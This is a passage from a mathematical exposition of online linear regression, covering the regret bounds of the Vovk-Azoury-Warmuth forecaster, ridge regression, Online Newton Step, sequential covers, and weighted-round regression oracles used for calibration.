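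$$(p_t-y_t)^2=M_t-M_{t-1}+h_ty_t^2-\frac{h_t}{1-h_t}\,p_t^2 .$$

The last term only helps the forecaster, so we can drop it. When we add up the rounds, the differences $M_t-M_{t-1}$ collapse to $M_T$, and

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2\le M_T+Y^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t .$$

Adding $x_tx_t^{\top}$ to $A_{t-1}$ multiplies its determinant by $1/(1-h_t)$. Hence

$$h_t\le-\ln(1-h_t)=\ln\frac{\det A_t}{\det A_{t-1}},$$

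and these logarithms sum to $\ln\det(A_T/a)$. Because $M_T\le L_T(\theta)+a\|\theta\|^2$ for every $\theta$, this is the bound from the Gaussian integral, now without any condition on what the linear rules predict.

### How large the bound is

If no coordinate of any covariate exceeds $X$ in absolute value, each diagonal entry of $A_T/a$ is at most $1+TX^2/a$. The determinant of such a matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries, so the regret against $\theta$ is at most

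$$a\|\theta\|^2+dY^2\ln\Bigl(1+\frac{TX^2}{a}\Bigr).$$

This is the bound in Vovk's theorem. With $a=X=Y=1$ it becomes $\|\theta\|^2+d\ln(T+1)$. For five covariates, 10,000 rounds and a comparator with $\|\theta\|=2$, the regret is at most about 50, or 0.005 per round. A looser form of the bound, $\|\theta\|^2+2d\ln(T+1)$, gives about 96, which is under 0.01 per round. For comparison, always predicting 0 has a total loss of 10,000 if every label is 1 or −1.

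If the only covariate always equals 1, the linear rules are constants. Shifting the labels from $[0,1]$ to $[-\frac12,\frac12]$ gives $Y=1/2$, and the bound with $a=1$ is then $\frac14+\frac14\ln(T+1)$. The uniform prior on constants gave $1+\frac14\ln T$, which has the same coefficient on the logarithm.

Dean Foster proved the first result of this kind in *Prediction in the Worst Case* (1991). According to Malek and Bartlett's *Horizon-Independent Minimax Linear Regression*, Foster considered binary labels and coefficients whose absolute values have a bounded sum, and proved that a form of ridge regression has regret of order $d\ln(dT)$. Vovk contributed the new forecaster and a bound with the best possible constant. Translated to Vovk's setting with labels ±1 and $\|\theta\|\le1$, Foster's result gives a bound of $8d\ln(2d(T+1))+8$. With five covariates and 10,000 rounds, this bound is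 about 469, compared with 47 for Vovk's.

Katy Azoury and Manfred Warmuth published an analysis of the same forecaster in 2001. Malek and Bartlett credit them and Jürgen Forster with showing that it is *last-step minimax*. A last-step minimax forecaster treats the current round as the last one and picks the prediction with the smallest worst-case regret, counting the penalty $a\|\theta\|^2$ as part of the comparator's loss. This rule gives the same $p_t$, provided that $p_t$ lies within the range of the labels, so looking only one step ahead is enough to get the logarithmic bound.

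The forecaster can update $A_t^{-1}$ from the previous round's inverse with about $d^2$ operations per round. Gradient descent needs only about $d$, which is about a thousand times fewer with a thousand covariates, but its guarantees are weaker.

### What the current covariate adds

Ordinary ridge regression leaves $x_t$ out of the matrix and predicts $r_t=x_t\cdot A_{t-1}^{-1}b_{t-1}$. The two forecasts satisfy

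$$p_t=(1-h_t)\,r_t ,$$

so including $x_t$ shrinks the prediction towards 0, and shrinks it most when the covariate is unlike anything seen before. On familiar covariates $h_t$ is small and the two forecasts nearly agree.

To see what the shrinkage gains, substitute this relation into the identity for $M_t$. The result is

$$M_t-M_{t-1}=(1-h_t)(r_t-y_t)^2 .$$

In each round, ridge regression's loss thus exceeds the growth in $M_t$ by $h_t(r_t-y_t)^2$. Even if the forecaster clips its predictions to $[-Y, Y]$, the error can be as large as $2Y$, and the excess as large as $4Y^2h_t$. For the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster, the excess is at most $Y^2h_t$. Ridge regression therefore also has logarithmic regret when the covariates are bounded, but its constant can be four times as large.

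Vovk gives an example in which the total losses differ by this factor. There is one covariate, each value is far larger than the one before, and the labels alternate between 1 and −1. Ridge regression fits the most recent round almost perfectly, then makes a huge prediction with the same sign as the last label. Clipping that prediction to [−1, 1] gives the opposite of the next label, so the loss is 4 in every round. The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster predicts close to 0 and loses about 1 per round, about the same as the best linear rule.

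Even if the covariate only doubles each round, ridge regression still predicts approximately the previous label and loses about 4 per round. The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster's predictions approach a quarter of the previous label, and it loses about 1.56 per round. The best rule loses about 1 per round, so even the better forecaster's regret grows in proportion to $T$. This is consistent with the bound because $\ln\det(A_T/a)$ also grows in proportion to $T$ when the covariates grow exponentially.

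### Why no forecaster can beat $d\ln T$

Vovk also proved that the coefficient $d$ is optimal. For every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a constant $C$ and a random way of choosing bounded covariates and labels for which every forecaster has an expected regret of at least

$$(d-\varepsilon)Y^2\ln T-C .$$

Gaillard and colleagues give a more explicit lower bound on regret, $dY^2(\ln T-3-\ln d-\ln\ln T)$ for $T\ge8$. It holds even if the forecaster knows all the covariates in advance.

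Their adversary makes the forecaster estimate the biases of $d$ separate coins. In each round one randomly chosen covariate equals 1 and the others equal 0, and the label is a toss of that covariate's coin. The linear rule whose coefficients are the true biases is the best one on average. A forecaster who has seen $\tau$ tosses of a nearly fair coin cannot estimate its bias with an expected squared error much below $1/(4\tau)$. Each coin is tossed about $T/d$ times, so these errors add up to about $\frac14\ln(T/d)$ per coin and $\frac d4\ln(T/d)$ in total. Stretching the labels from $[0,1]$ to $[-Y,Y]$ multiplies squared errors by $4Y^2$, which gives $dY^2\ln(T/d)$.

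The biases have to be close to 1/2, where tosses are noisiest, but uncertain enough that the forecaster cannot just guess 1/2. Gaillard and colleagues draw them from a distribution that narrows slowly as $T$ grows, which produces the $\ln\ln T$ term. For five covariates, 10,000 rounds and $Y=1$, their lower bound is about 12 and the upper bound is about 50. The upper bound could therefore still be four times too high at 10,000 rounds, although both bounds have the same coefficient of $\ln T$.

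The logarithm comes from adding up errors that shrink in proportion to $1/t$. Forster and Warmuth, in *Relative Expected Instantaneous Loss Bounds*, modify Vovk's algorithm so that after $T-1$ independent draws from one distribution, its expected excess loss on the next draw is of order $1/T$. Standard methods for converting a regret bound into such a guarantee give only $(\ln T)/T$.

### Can the bound avoid the scale of the problem?

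The upper bound, unlike the lower bound, depends on $\|\theta\|$ and on the size of the covariates. Yet the choice of units should not matter. Expressing every covariate in metres instead of kilometres multiplies its values by a thousand and divides the coefficients by a thousand, which leaves the linear rules' predictions unchanged.

When the forecaster knows all the covariates beforehand, it can remove this dependence. Gaillard and colleagues replace the penalty $a\|\theta\|^2$ with $a\sum_{s\le T}(\theta\cdot x_s)^2$, which measures the size of a rule's predictions instead of its coefficients. This amounts to rescaling the covariates so that $\sum_s x_sx_s^{\top}$ becomes the identity matrix. The logarithmic term is then $dY^2\ln(1+1/a)$, and the penalty for the best rule is at most $aTY^2$, because the predictions of a least-squares fit are never larger in total square than the labels.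 Setting $a=d/T$ gives

$$dY^2\ln\Bigl(1+\frac Td\Bigr)+dY^2$$

against every $\theta$, however large. In the running example this is about 43. Earlier explicit bounds of this kind had a leading term of $2dY^2\ln T$, so this result closed the gap to the lower bound.

A forecaster who sees the covariates one at a time cannot compute that penalty, but Gaillard and colleagues found that the forecaster can leave it out. With $a=0$, and a generalised inverse when $A_t$ is not invertible, the regret against all linear rules is at most $dY^2\ln T$ plus a term that stops growing once the covariates have covered every direction. The imaginary label therefore matters more than the penalty. But the extra term depends on the covariates and can be arbitrarily large, so Gaillard and colleagues left open whether any forecaster has a logarithmic bound that holds for all covariates and all coefficients at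 once.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) settled the question in *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression*. Such a bound exists with one covariate, and their algorithm achieves regret of order $\ln T$. With two or more covariates, an adversary can force regret arbitrarily close to $T$.

The identity for ridge regression gives a short version of the impossibility proof. Let the labels be fair coin tosses between 1 and −1. No forecaster can then expect to lose less than 1 per round. Before each round, the adversary finds the $\theta$ that minimises the penalised past loss and picks a covariate for which this $\theta$ predicts 0. In two or more dimensions, such a direction always exists. The adversary also makes the covariate long enough for its leverage $h_t$ to be 0.9. Ridge regression predicts $r_t=0$, so

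$$M_t-M_{t-1}=(1-0.9)(0-y_t)^2=0.1 .$$

After $T$ rounds, some linear rule has a total loss of at most $0.1\,T$, while the forecaster's total loss is at least $T$ on average. The regret is therefore at least $0.9\,T$, and a leverage closer to 1 brings it closer to $T$. This is possible because each new covariate is so large that a small change in $\theta$ fits its label while still fitting the earlier ones.

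The covariates in this construction grow exponentially, but bounding their size does not rule it out. An adversary who knows $T$ can divide them all by a common factor so that none is longer than 1, which multiplies the best $\theta$ by the same factor. A logarithmic guarantee in more than one dimension therefore has to limit the coefficients as well, as Vovk's does through $a\|\theta\|^2$.

With a single covariate the adversary has no such direction, because a nonzero $\theta$ predicts 0 only when the covariate is 0. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues sorts the covariate's values into bands, with each band's upper end $T^2$ times its lower end, and restarts whenever a value exceeds the current band. If labels lie between −1 and 1, the absolute value of the best $\theta$ in hindsight is at most $\sqrt T$ divided by the largest absolute value of the covariate, so this $\theta$ predicts almost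 exactly 0 in all but the top two bands. In those lower bands the forecaster only has to do nearly as well as a rule that always predicts 0.

To do so, it averages the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecast with the prediction 0, using exponential weights that start almost entirely on 0. This starting weight limits its excess loss over the zero rule to $1/T$ in each band, and there are at most $T$ bands. The small initial weight on the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecast adds only a multiple of $\ln T$ to the regret in the top two bands.

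Weaker adversaries allow better guarantees in higher dimensions. Chen and colleagues show that regret grows only like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, if the adversary must draw each covariate from a distribution whose density is at most a constant times that of some fixed distribution. Malek and Bartlett study a forecaster who receives a matrix describing the total size of future covariates. If the adversary respects that matrix and some further constraints, the forecaster can compute the exact minimax strategy without knowing the covariates or the number of rounds in advance.

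All of these bounds compare the forecaster with a single fixed $\theta$. Jacobsen and Cutkosky (2024), in *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting*, show that the standard forecaster can fail badly against a $\theta$ that changes over time. They also show that a version that gives less weight to older rounds achieves the best possible regret when its discount factor is well chosen.

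### Richer classes and their covers

Many useful comparators are not linear. One way to compete with an infinite class is to replace it with a finite *cover*, a list of rules such that every rule in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of some rule on the list at every possible covariate. For labels and predictions between 0 and 1, replacing a rule with its neighbour on the list changes its loss by at most $2\varepsilon$ per round. Running the aggregating algorithm on a list of $N(\varepsilon)$ rules therefore gives a regret of at most

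$$\tfrac12\ln N(\varepsilon)+2\varepsilon T .$$

The logarithm of the size of the smallest cover is the *metric entropy* of the class. For functions of $q$ variables, each variable between 0 and 1, whose value never changes by more than the distance between two inputs, the metric entropy grows like $\varepsilon^{-q}$. Balancing the two terms then gives regret of order $T^{q/(q+1)}$, which is not the best possible rate. Rakhlin and Sridharan attribute this bound to earlier work by Vovk.

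A cover that works at every possible covariate can also be much larger than necessary. With random data, the cover only has to work at the covariates in the sample, so it may be far smaller. But this approach can fail when an adversary chooses covariates in response to past labels.

A threshold rule predicts 1 when $x$ is at or above some threshold $c$ between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. On any $T$ fixed covariates, these rules produce at most $T+1$ different sequences of predictions, so a list of $T+1$ rules is enough to reproduce them all. If the forecaster knew the covariates in advance, it could use this list to keep its regret to at most $\frac12\ln(T+1)$.

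Now suppose the adversary chooses each covariate by binary search. It starts with $x_1=1/2$ and tosses a fair coin for the label. If the label is 1, the thresholds consistent with it are those up to 1/2, and the next covariate is 1/4. If the label is 0, the next covariate is 3/4. The adversary keeps choosing the midpoint of the remaining thresholds and tossing a fair coin for each label. After $T$ rounds, some threshold rule has predicted every label correctly, whatever the coin tosses were. The forecaster's expected loss is at least 1/4 per round, so the expected regret is at least $T/4$.

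Rakhlin and Sridharan handle such adversaries by defining covers on trees. A covariate tree lists the covariate the adversary will show after every possible sequence of binary outcomes, and each sequence follows one path through the tree. A *sequential cover* at scale $\beta$ is a set of prediction trees such that, for every rule and every path, at least one tree's predictions along that path are at most $\beta$ from the rule's in root-mean-square distance. The *sequential entropy* of the class is the logarithm of the size of the smallest such cover for the covariate tree that needs the largest one.

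In the binary-search example, each of the $2^T$ paths has its own threshold rule that matches all the outcomes. A tree of predictions can match the outcomes exactly along only one path, so an exact cover needs $2^T$ trees. The logarithm of the cover's size is therefore proportional to $T$, compared with only $\ln(T+1)$ for fixed covariates. For many other classes, the sequential entropy is no larger than the metric entropy and may be much smaller. It can be finite even when no finite list of rules covers the class at every covariate.

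### Rates and the phase transition

If the sequential entropy grows like $\beta^{-q}$, Rakhlin and Sridharan show that the best possible regret is of order

$$T^{q/(q+2)}\ \text{ for }q<2,\qquad T^{1-1/q}\ \text{ for }q>2 .$$

At $q=2$ both exponents equal 1/2, and the upper bound has an extra factor of $\ln T$. The lower bounds match up to logarithms, although for $q<2$ the proof applies to a slightly modified class with the same entropy growth. The table's third column shows what the aggregating algorithm achieves on an ordinary cover whose metric entropy grows at the same rate. All entries omit constants, and those for $q\ge1$ also omit logarithms.

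| Comparator class | Optimal regret | Aggregating one ordinary cover |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ rules | $\ln N$ | $\ln N$ |
| Linear rules with $d$ bounded coefficients | $d\ln T$ | $d\ln T$ |
| Entropy $\beta^{-1}$ | $T^{1/3}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Entropy $\beta^{-2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Entropy $\beta^{-4}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{4/5}$ |

The improvement comes from using covers at many scales, a technique known as *chaining*. A coarse cover at scale $\gamma$ contributes its entropy, $\gamma^{-q}$, to the regret, just as a finite list of rules would. Below that scale, successively finer covers correct the remaining differences. Each correction is small, so its contribution depends on the size of the correction as well as on the number of rules. Down to a smallest scale $\rho$, the total is of order

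$$\gamma^{-q}+\sqrt T\int_\rho^\gamma\delta^{-q/2}\,d\delta+\rho T .$$

For $q<2$ the integral stays finite as $\rho$ goes to 0, and the middle term is of order $\sqrt T\,\gamma^{1-q/2}$. Balancing it with the first term at $\gamma=T^{-1/(q+2)}$ gives a bound of order $T^{q/(q+2)}$. For $q>2$ the finest scales dominate the integral, so the coarse cover no longer affects the rate. Balancing the last two terms at $\rho=T^{-1/q}$ gives $T^{1-1/q}$.

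The curvature of squared loss keeps the coarse cover's contribution as low as $\gamma^{-q}$. For $q>2$ this advantage disappears, and the forecaster could get the same rate with a linear approximation to the loss.

Statistical learning from independent random data has the same rates and the same transition at $q=2$. Rakhlin and Sridharan conclude that an adversary who chooses the covariates makes the problem no harder, up to logarithmic factors, when sequential entropy grows like its counterpart for random data. This condition can fail even for a very simple class, such as the threshold rules.

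### When no efficient algorithm is available

Some forecaster can achieve these rates if computation is unlimited. An ordinary cover with entropy $\varepsilon^{-3}$ contains about $e^{1000}$ rules at $\varepsilon=0.1$, too many to run the aggregating algorithm on. Rakhlin and Sridharan describe a forecaster that reaches the optimal rates. In each round it computes a worst-case value for the rest of the game if the label is $Y$ and another if it is $-Y$, then predicts their difference divided by $4Y$. The prediction has the same form as the substitution rule, but each value involves a maximum over all possible trees of future covariates, which is generally infeasible to compute.

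For some classes, a simpler upper bound can replace that worst-case value. This gives a forecaster based on exponential weights for a finite class, and the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster for linear rules. Online Newton Step uses similar matrix updates and also achieves logarithmic regret for other exp-concave losses.

Even where an exact algorithm exists, it may be slow. *Kernel methods* fit linear rules to a very large or infinite set of features by working only with similarities between covariates. Rokhlin (2025), in *A hierarchical Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster with discounting for online regression in RKHS*, notes that the exact kernel version of the forecaster needs about $t^2$ operations in round $t$, or $T^3$ in total, which is on the order of a trillion for 10,000 rounds. The exact forecaster's regret is logarithmic in $T$ when the data effectively occupy only a few dimensions. For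 kernel classes in general, Vovk proved regret of order $\sqrt T$ by methods that include defensive forecasting, which is related to calibration. Approximating the kernel with a limited number of random features reduces the work but adds an approximation error that the regret bound must include.

Researchers who use regression inside a larger procedure often avoid these difficulties by assuming a *regression oracle*. This is any online algorithm that predicts $y_t$ from $x_t$ before seeing $y_t$, and whose squared-loss regret against the comparator class is at most a known $R(T)$. The larger procedure uses only the predictions and the bound, so its guarantee can be stated in terms of $R(T)$ for any class. For linear rules, the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster is such an oracle, with $R(T)$ of order $d\ln T$. For neural networks, a user can substitute a practical learning algorithm but must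 usually assume that its regret is low.

The bound $R(T)$ must also hold against an adaptive adversary, because a procedure that calls an oracle often selects which rounds to pass to it, or what labels to attach to them, based on the oracle's earlier predictions. The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster meets this requirement because it is deterministic and its bound holds for every sequence.

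## What changes when rounds are weighted and the adversary is random?

A procedure that uses a regression oracle to produce calibrated forecasts needs more from it than an ordinary regret bound. Some rounds count for more than others, and the data may depend on random choices. Luo and colleagues put both requirements into a single assumption about the oracle. In round $t$:

1. The adversary chooses a covariate $x_t$, a label $y_t$ and a weight $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, but shows only $x_t$.
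2. The forecaster predicts a number $p_t$ between 0 and 1.
3. The adversary reveals $\alpha_t$ and $y_t$.
4. The forecaster pays the *scaled loss* $\alpha_t(p_t-y_t)^2$.

The oracle must guarantee that

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\bigl((p_t-y_t)^2-(f(x_t)-y_t)^2\bigr)\Bigr]\le r(T,\mathcal F),$$

where the expectation averages over the random choices of both the adversary and the forecaster. The quantity in the outer brackets is the *scaled external regret*. It equals the ordinary external regret when every weight is 1.

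A forecaster who ignores the weights can have large scaled regret. For example, the labels in the earlier sequence are 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. If the first half has weight 0, a forecaster who predicts the unweighted average of past labels incurs a loss of about $T/4$ in the second half, while always predicting 1 incurs no loss there.

The forecaster learns each round's weight only after making that round's prediction. This order matches the intended use, where $\alpha_t$ is the probability that the larger procedure announces a particular forecast. The procedure can compute this probability only after its regression algorithms have made their predictions.

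### Why a late weight does no harm with finitely many rules

In the aggregating algorithm, each rule $f$ has its own weight $w(f)$, separate from the weight of the round. A prediction $p$ is safe for the label $y$ in an ordinary round if

$$\sum_f w(f)\,e^{-\eta[(f-y)^2-(p-y)^2]}\le1 .$$

A round of weight $\alpha$ multiplies the exponent by $\alpha$, which raises each exponential to the power $\alpha$. Because $z^\alpha$ is concave for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, Jensen's inequality implies that the weighted average of the powers is at most the power of the weighted average, which is at most 1. So a prediction that is safe at full weight is also safe at every lower weight.

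The forecaster can thus predict as if the current round had weight 1, and use $\alpha_t$ only afterwards to multiply each rule's weight by $e^{-\eta\alpha_t(f(x_t)-y_t)^2}$. The rest of the regret proof is unchanged. With the substitution rule and $\eta=2$, the scaled regret against $N$ rules is at most $(\ln N)/2$, whatever the round weights $\alpha_t$.

The plain weighted average with $\eta=1/2$ also keeps its bound of $2\ln N$. Its proof requires the scaled loss to be exp-concave, and shrinking a loss preserves exp-concavity. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) states the equivalent fact that a function that is exp-concave at one rate is exp-concave at every lower rate.

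The adversary may set every weight to 1, so no forecaster can improve on $(\ln N)/2$ in general. But if the forecaster knows in advance that no weight will exceed 0.1, it can use a learning rate of 20, and the bound falls to $(\ln N)/20$.

### Linear rules with late weights

For linear rules, a change of scale removes the weights altogether, because

$$\alpha_t(\theta\cdot x_t-y_t)^2=\bigl(\theta\cdot(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_t)-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,y_t\bigr)^2 .$$

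Multiplying the covariate and the label by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ turns the weighted problem into an ordinary one with the same coefficients. The new labels still lie between $-Y$ and $Y$, and no covariate has grown. A forecaster who knew $\alpha_t$ in time could run the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster on the rescaled data and divide its prediction by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. Its prediction would be

$$x_t\cdot\bigl(A_{t-1}+\alpha_tx_tx_t^{\top}\bigr)^{-1}b_{t-1},$$

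where $A_t=aI+\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_sx_sx_s^{\top}$ and $b_t=\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_sy_sx_s$.

The forecaster cannot compute this, because the formula includes the current covariate at its true weight. To see how much depends on the missing weight, let $r_t=x_t\cdot A_{t-1}^{-1}b_{t-1}$ be the ridge regression forecast from the weighted past, and let $u_t=x_t\cdot A_{t-1}^{-1}x_t$. The prediction above then equals

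$$\frac{r_t}{1+\alpha_tu_t} .$$

The weight only determines how far to shrink $r_t$ towards 0. On familiar covariates $u_t$ is small, so the weight hardly matters.

The argument for finitely many rules suggests assuming that the current weight is 1 and predicting $p_t=r_t/(1+u_t)$. A direct calculation confirms that this works. Let $M_t$ be the smallest value of $a\|\theta\|^2$ plus the scaled loss of $\theta$ up to round $t$. The earlier identity for ridge regression becomes

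$$M_t-M_{t-1}=\frac{\alpha_t(r_t-y_t)^2}{1+\alpha_tu_t} .$$

The leverage of the rescaled covariate is $h_t=\alpha_tu_t/(1+\alpha_tu_t)$. After substituting $r_t=(1+u_t)p_t$, the difference between the forecaster's scaled loss and $M_t-M_{t-1}$ is a quadratic function of $p_t$. Its largest possible value gives

$$\alpha_t(p_t-y_t)^2-(M_t-M_{t-1})\le h_ty_t^2\Bigl(\alpha_t+\frac{(1-\alpha_t)^2}{2-\alpha_t+u_t}\Bigr)\le\frac{h_ty_t^2}{2-\alpha_t}\le h_tY^2 .$$

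This is the same limit on the excess as in the unweighted proof, and the leverages again add up to at most $\ln\det(A_T/a)$. If no covariate is longer than 1, the scaled regret against $\theta$ is therefore at most

$$a\|\theta\|^2+dY^2\ln\Bigl(1+\frac{\sum_t\alpha_t}{ad}\Bigr).$$

The forecaster would get the same bound if it knew each weight in time to use it in that round's prediction. Ridge regression does not use the current weight, so it also works here. As in the unweighted case, when its predictions are clipped to $[-Y,Y]$, the logarithmic term in its bound has a coefficient four times as large as the forecaster's.

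### Online Newton Step

Luo and colleagues use a different algorithm, *Online Newton Step*, which Hazan, Agarwal and Kale introduced in 2007 for exp-concave losses in general. In their setting, covariates have length at most 1 and the coefficients lie in a ball of radius 4. The algorithm starts with $\theta_1=0$ and $B_0=\varepsilon I$, and has a step-size parameter $\gamma$. In round $t$ it does the following:

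1. It predicts $\theta_t\cdot x_t$, clipped to the interval from 0 to 1.
2. After learning $\alpha_t$ and $y_t$, it computes the gradient of the scaled loss without clipping,
$$\nabla_t=2\alpha_t(\theta_t\cdot x_t-y_t)\,x_t .$$
3. It sets $B_t=B_{t-1}+\nabla_t\nabla_t^{\top}$.
4. It moves to $\theta_t-\frac1\gamma B_t^{-1}\nabla_t$. If this point lies outside the ball, it takes as $\theta_{t+1}$ the point $\theta$ of the ball that is closest to it, measuring the squared length of a difference $v$ by $v\cdot B_tv$.

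The algorithm uses the current weight only in step 2, after making its prediction, so it doesn't matter that the weight arrives late. A round of weight 0 leaves the coefficients unchanged.

Ordinary gradient descent moves along $-\nabla_t$ without the matrix. It has logarithmic regret if every loss is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the squared loss of a linear rule is not strongly convex unless the forecaster adds a penalty. Changing $\theta$ in a direction perpendicular to $x_t$ leaves the prediction and the loss unchanged. But the loss curves in the direction of its gradient, and exp-concavity requires only this.

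For a loss $\ell(z)$ that depends on a single number $z$, the function $e^{-\eta\ell(z)}$ is concave if

$$\ell''(z)\ge\eta\,\ell'(z)^2 .$$

With $\ell(z)=\alpha(z-y)^2$, this condition is $2\alpha\ge4\eta\alpha^2(z-y)^2$, or $\eta\le1/(2\alpha(z-y)^2)$ when the weight and the error are not 0. Since $z=\theta\cdot x$ lies between −4 and 4 and the label is between 0 and 1, the error is at most 5. The weight is at most 1, so the scaled loss is $\frac1{50}$-exp-concave in $z$. It is also $\frac1{50}$-exp-concave in $\theta$, because $z$ is a linear function of $\theta$. *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* (2026) gives a constant of $1/B^2$ for half the squared loss with errors up to $B$. Doubling the loss halves the constant, which also gives 1/50 for $B=5$.

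### The regret of Online Newton Step

The proof starts by comparing the loss at $\theta_t$ with the loss at any other $\theta$ in the ball. The loss is quadratic, so the difference is exactly

$$\nabla_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta)-\alpha_t\bigl(x_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta)\bigr)^2 .$$

Since errors are at most 5 and weights at most 1, the square of $\nabla_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta)$ is at most 100 times the last term. The difference is therefore at most

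$$\nabla_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta)-\frac\gamma2\bigl(\nabla_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta)\bigr)^2,\qquad\gamma=\frac1{50} .$$

Write $\|v\|_B^2$ for $v\cdot Bv$. Projecting onto the ball cannot increase the distance to a point inside it, so step 4 implies

$$\nabla_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta)\le\frac\gamma2\Bigl(\|\theta_t-\theta\|_{B_t}^2-\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta\|_{B_t}^2\Bigr)+\frac1{2\gamma}\nabla_t\cdot B_t^{-1}\nabla_t .$$

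When we add up the rounds, the distances would cancel if the matrix stayed the same. But $B_t$ exceeds $B_{t-1}$ by $\nabla_t\nabla_t^{\top}$, which leaves an extra $\frac\gamma2(\nabla_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta))^2$ in each round. The curvature of the loss supplies exactly this amount with a minus sign. The scaled regret is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}2\|\theta\|^2+\frac1{2\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_t\cdot B_t^{-1}\nabla_t .$$

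The terms of the sum are leverages, with gradients in place of covariates, and add up to at most $\ln\det(B_T/\varepsilon)$. Each gradient has squared length at most $100\,\alpha_t$. With $\varepsilon=100$, the scaled regret against every $\theta$ in the ball is therefore at most

$$16+25\,d\ln\Bigl(1+\frac{\sum_t\alpha_t}d\Bigr).$$

Clipping never moves a prediction farther from the label, so the bound also holds for the clipped predictions. The total weight is at most $T$, so the regret is of order $d\log T$, as Luo and colleagues state.

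The full-weight version of the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster has a smaller bound than Online Newton Step. With $a=1$ and $Y=1$, its scaled regret against the same rules is at most $16+d\ln(1+\sum_t\alpha_t/d)$. For five covariates and a total weight of 10,000, this is about 54, compared with 966 for Online Newton Step, whose bound has a factor of 25 before the logarithm. That factor is the square of the largest possible error before clipping.

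General bounds for exp-concave losses are even looser. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives $5(1/\eta+GD)\,d\ln T$, where $\eta$ is the exp-concavity constant, $G$ the largest gradient length and $D$ the diameter of the set of coefficients. Here $1/\eta=50$, $G=10$ and $D=8$, so the bound is $650\,d\ln T$. For five covariates and 10,000 rounds this is about 29,900, although a forecaster who predicts between 0 and 1 cannot lose more than 10,000. *A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2025) uses an improved inequality that reduces the coefficient of the logarithm to $80\,d$. These constants do not change the rate, but they determine how many rounds must pass before the bound is smaller than the largest possible loss.

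The projection in step 4 can also be slow. Wang and colleagues note that it takes about $d^3$ operations in practice, while the other steps take about $d^2$. Their variant, LightONS, lets the coefficients leave the ball and projects them back only when they leave a larger ball. It keeps the regret at order $d\log T$ and needs only about $\sqrt T$ projections, up to a logarithmic factor.

*The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (2018) derives Online Newton Step from exponential weights. The derivation uses a Gaussian prior like Vovk's, but replaces each loss with the quadratic function from the proof above.

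The earlier reduction by Garg and colleagues needs only an unweighted regression oracle, so for linear rules it can use the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster unmodified.

### Bounds that grow with the total weight

The bounds for linear rules depend on $\sum_t\alpha_t$ instead of the number of rounds. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) requires bounds of this kind from the start. Its version of the problem has no covariates, and the comparators are the points of a fixed convex set. For squared loss and predictions between 0 and 1, the comparators are the constants.

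Their algorithm is gradient descent with a step size that depends on the total weight so far, $G_t=\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_s$. For squared loss the update is

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+\frac{\alpha_t}{\max(G_t,1)}\,(y_t-p_t).$$

Once the total weight reaches 1, each new label enters in proportion to its share of the total, as in a running weighted average. The regret bound comes from adding up $\alpha_t^2/\max(G_t,1)$. A round of weight $\alpha_t$ increases $G_t$ by only $\alpha_t$, so this sum is at most the area under a curve that falls like $1/G$. The scaled regret is then at most

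$$\ln(G_T+1)+1 .$$

If the weights add up to 10 over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 3.4. Replacing $G_T$ with $T$ would give 10.2, which is useless because predictions between 0 and 1 have a total weighted loss of at most 10.

The difference is much larger for losses without curvature. For convex losses with slope at most 1, Fishelson and colleagues bound the scaled regret of gradient descent by $\sqrt{2G_T}$. If a procedure runs 100 copies of the algorithm for 10,000 rounds, and the copies' weights sum to 1 in each round, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their regret bounds sum to at most $\sqrt{2\cdot100\cdot10{,}000}\approx1{,}414$. Bounds of $\sqrt{2T}$ would sum to ten times as much.

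*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives a case where this loss occurs. It compares exponential weights, whose regret at each forecast value depends on the probability of announcing that value, with a more efficient learner whose regret grows with the number of rounds. For a target error of $\varepsilon$, the more efficient learner loses a factor of $1/\varepsilon$.

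### The best rule in advance and in hindsight

When the data are random, it matters whether the comparator is chosen before or after they are known. Luo and colleagues put the supremum inside the expectation, so the comparator is the best rule for the data that actually occurred. A weaker guarantee puts it outside:

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\bigl((p_t-y_t)^2-(f(x_t)-y_t)^2\bigr)\Bigr]\le r(T,\mathcal F).$$

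This limits the average regret against each rule separately, and no rule can benefit from being selected after the fact.

The difference already appears when the labels are fair coin tosses. Suppose every weight is 1, the forecaster always predicts 1/2, and the comparators are the constants between 0 and 1. The forecaster's total loss over $T$ rounds is exactly $T/4$. A constant $c$ fixed in advance has an expected loss of $T/4+T(c-1/2)^2$, so the best such constant is $c=1/2$, and the regret against it is 0.

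In hindsight, the best constant is the observed frequency of ones, $\bar y$. The regret against it is

$$T\bigl(\bar y-\tfrac12\bigr)^2 .$$

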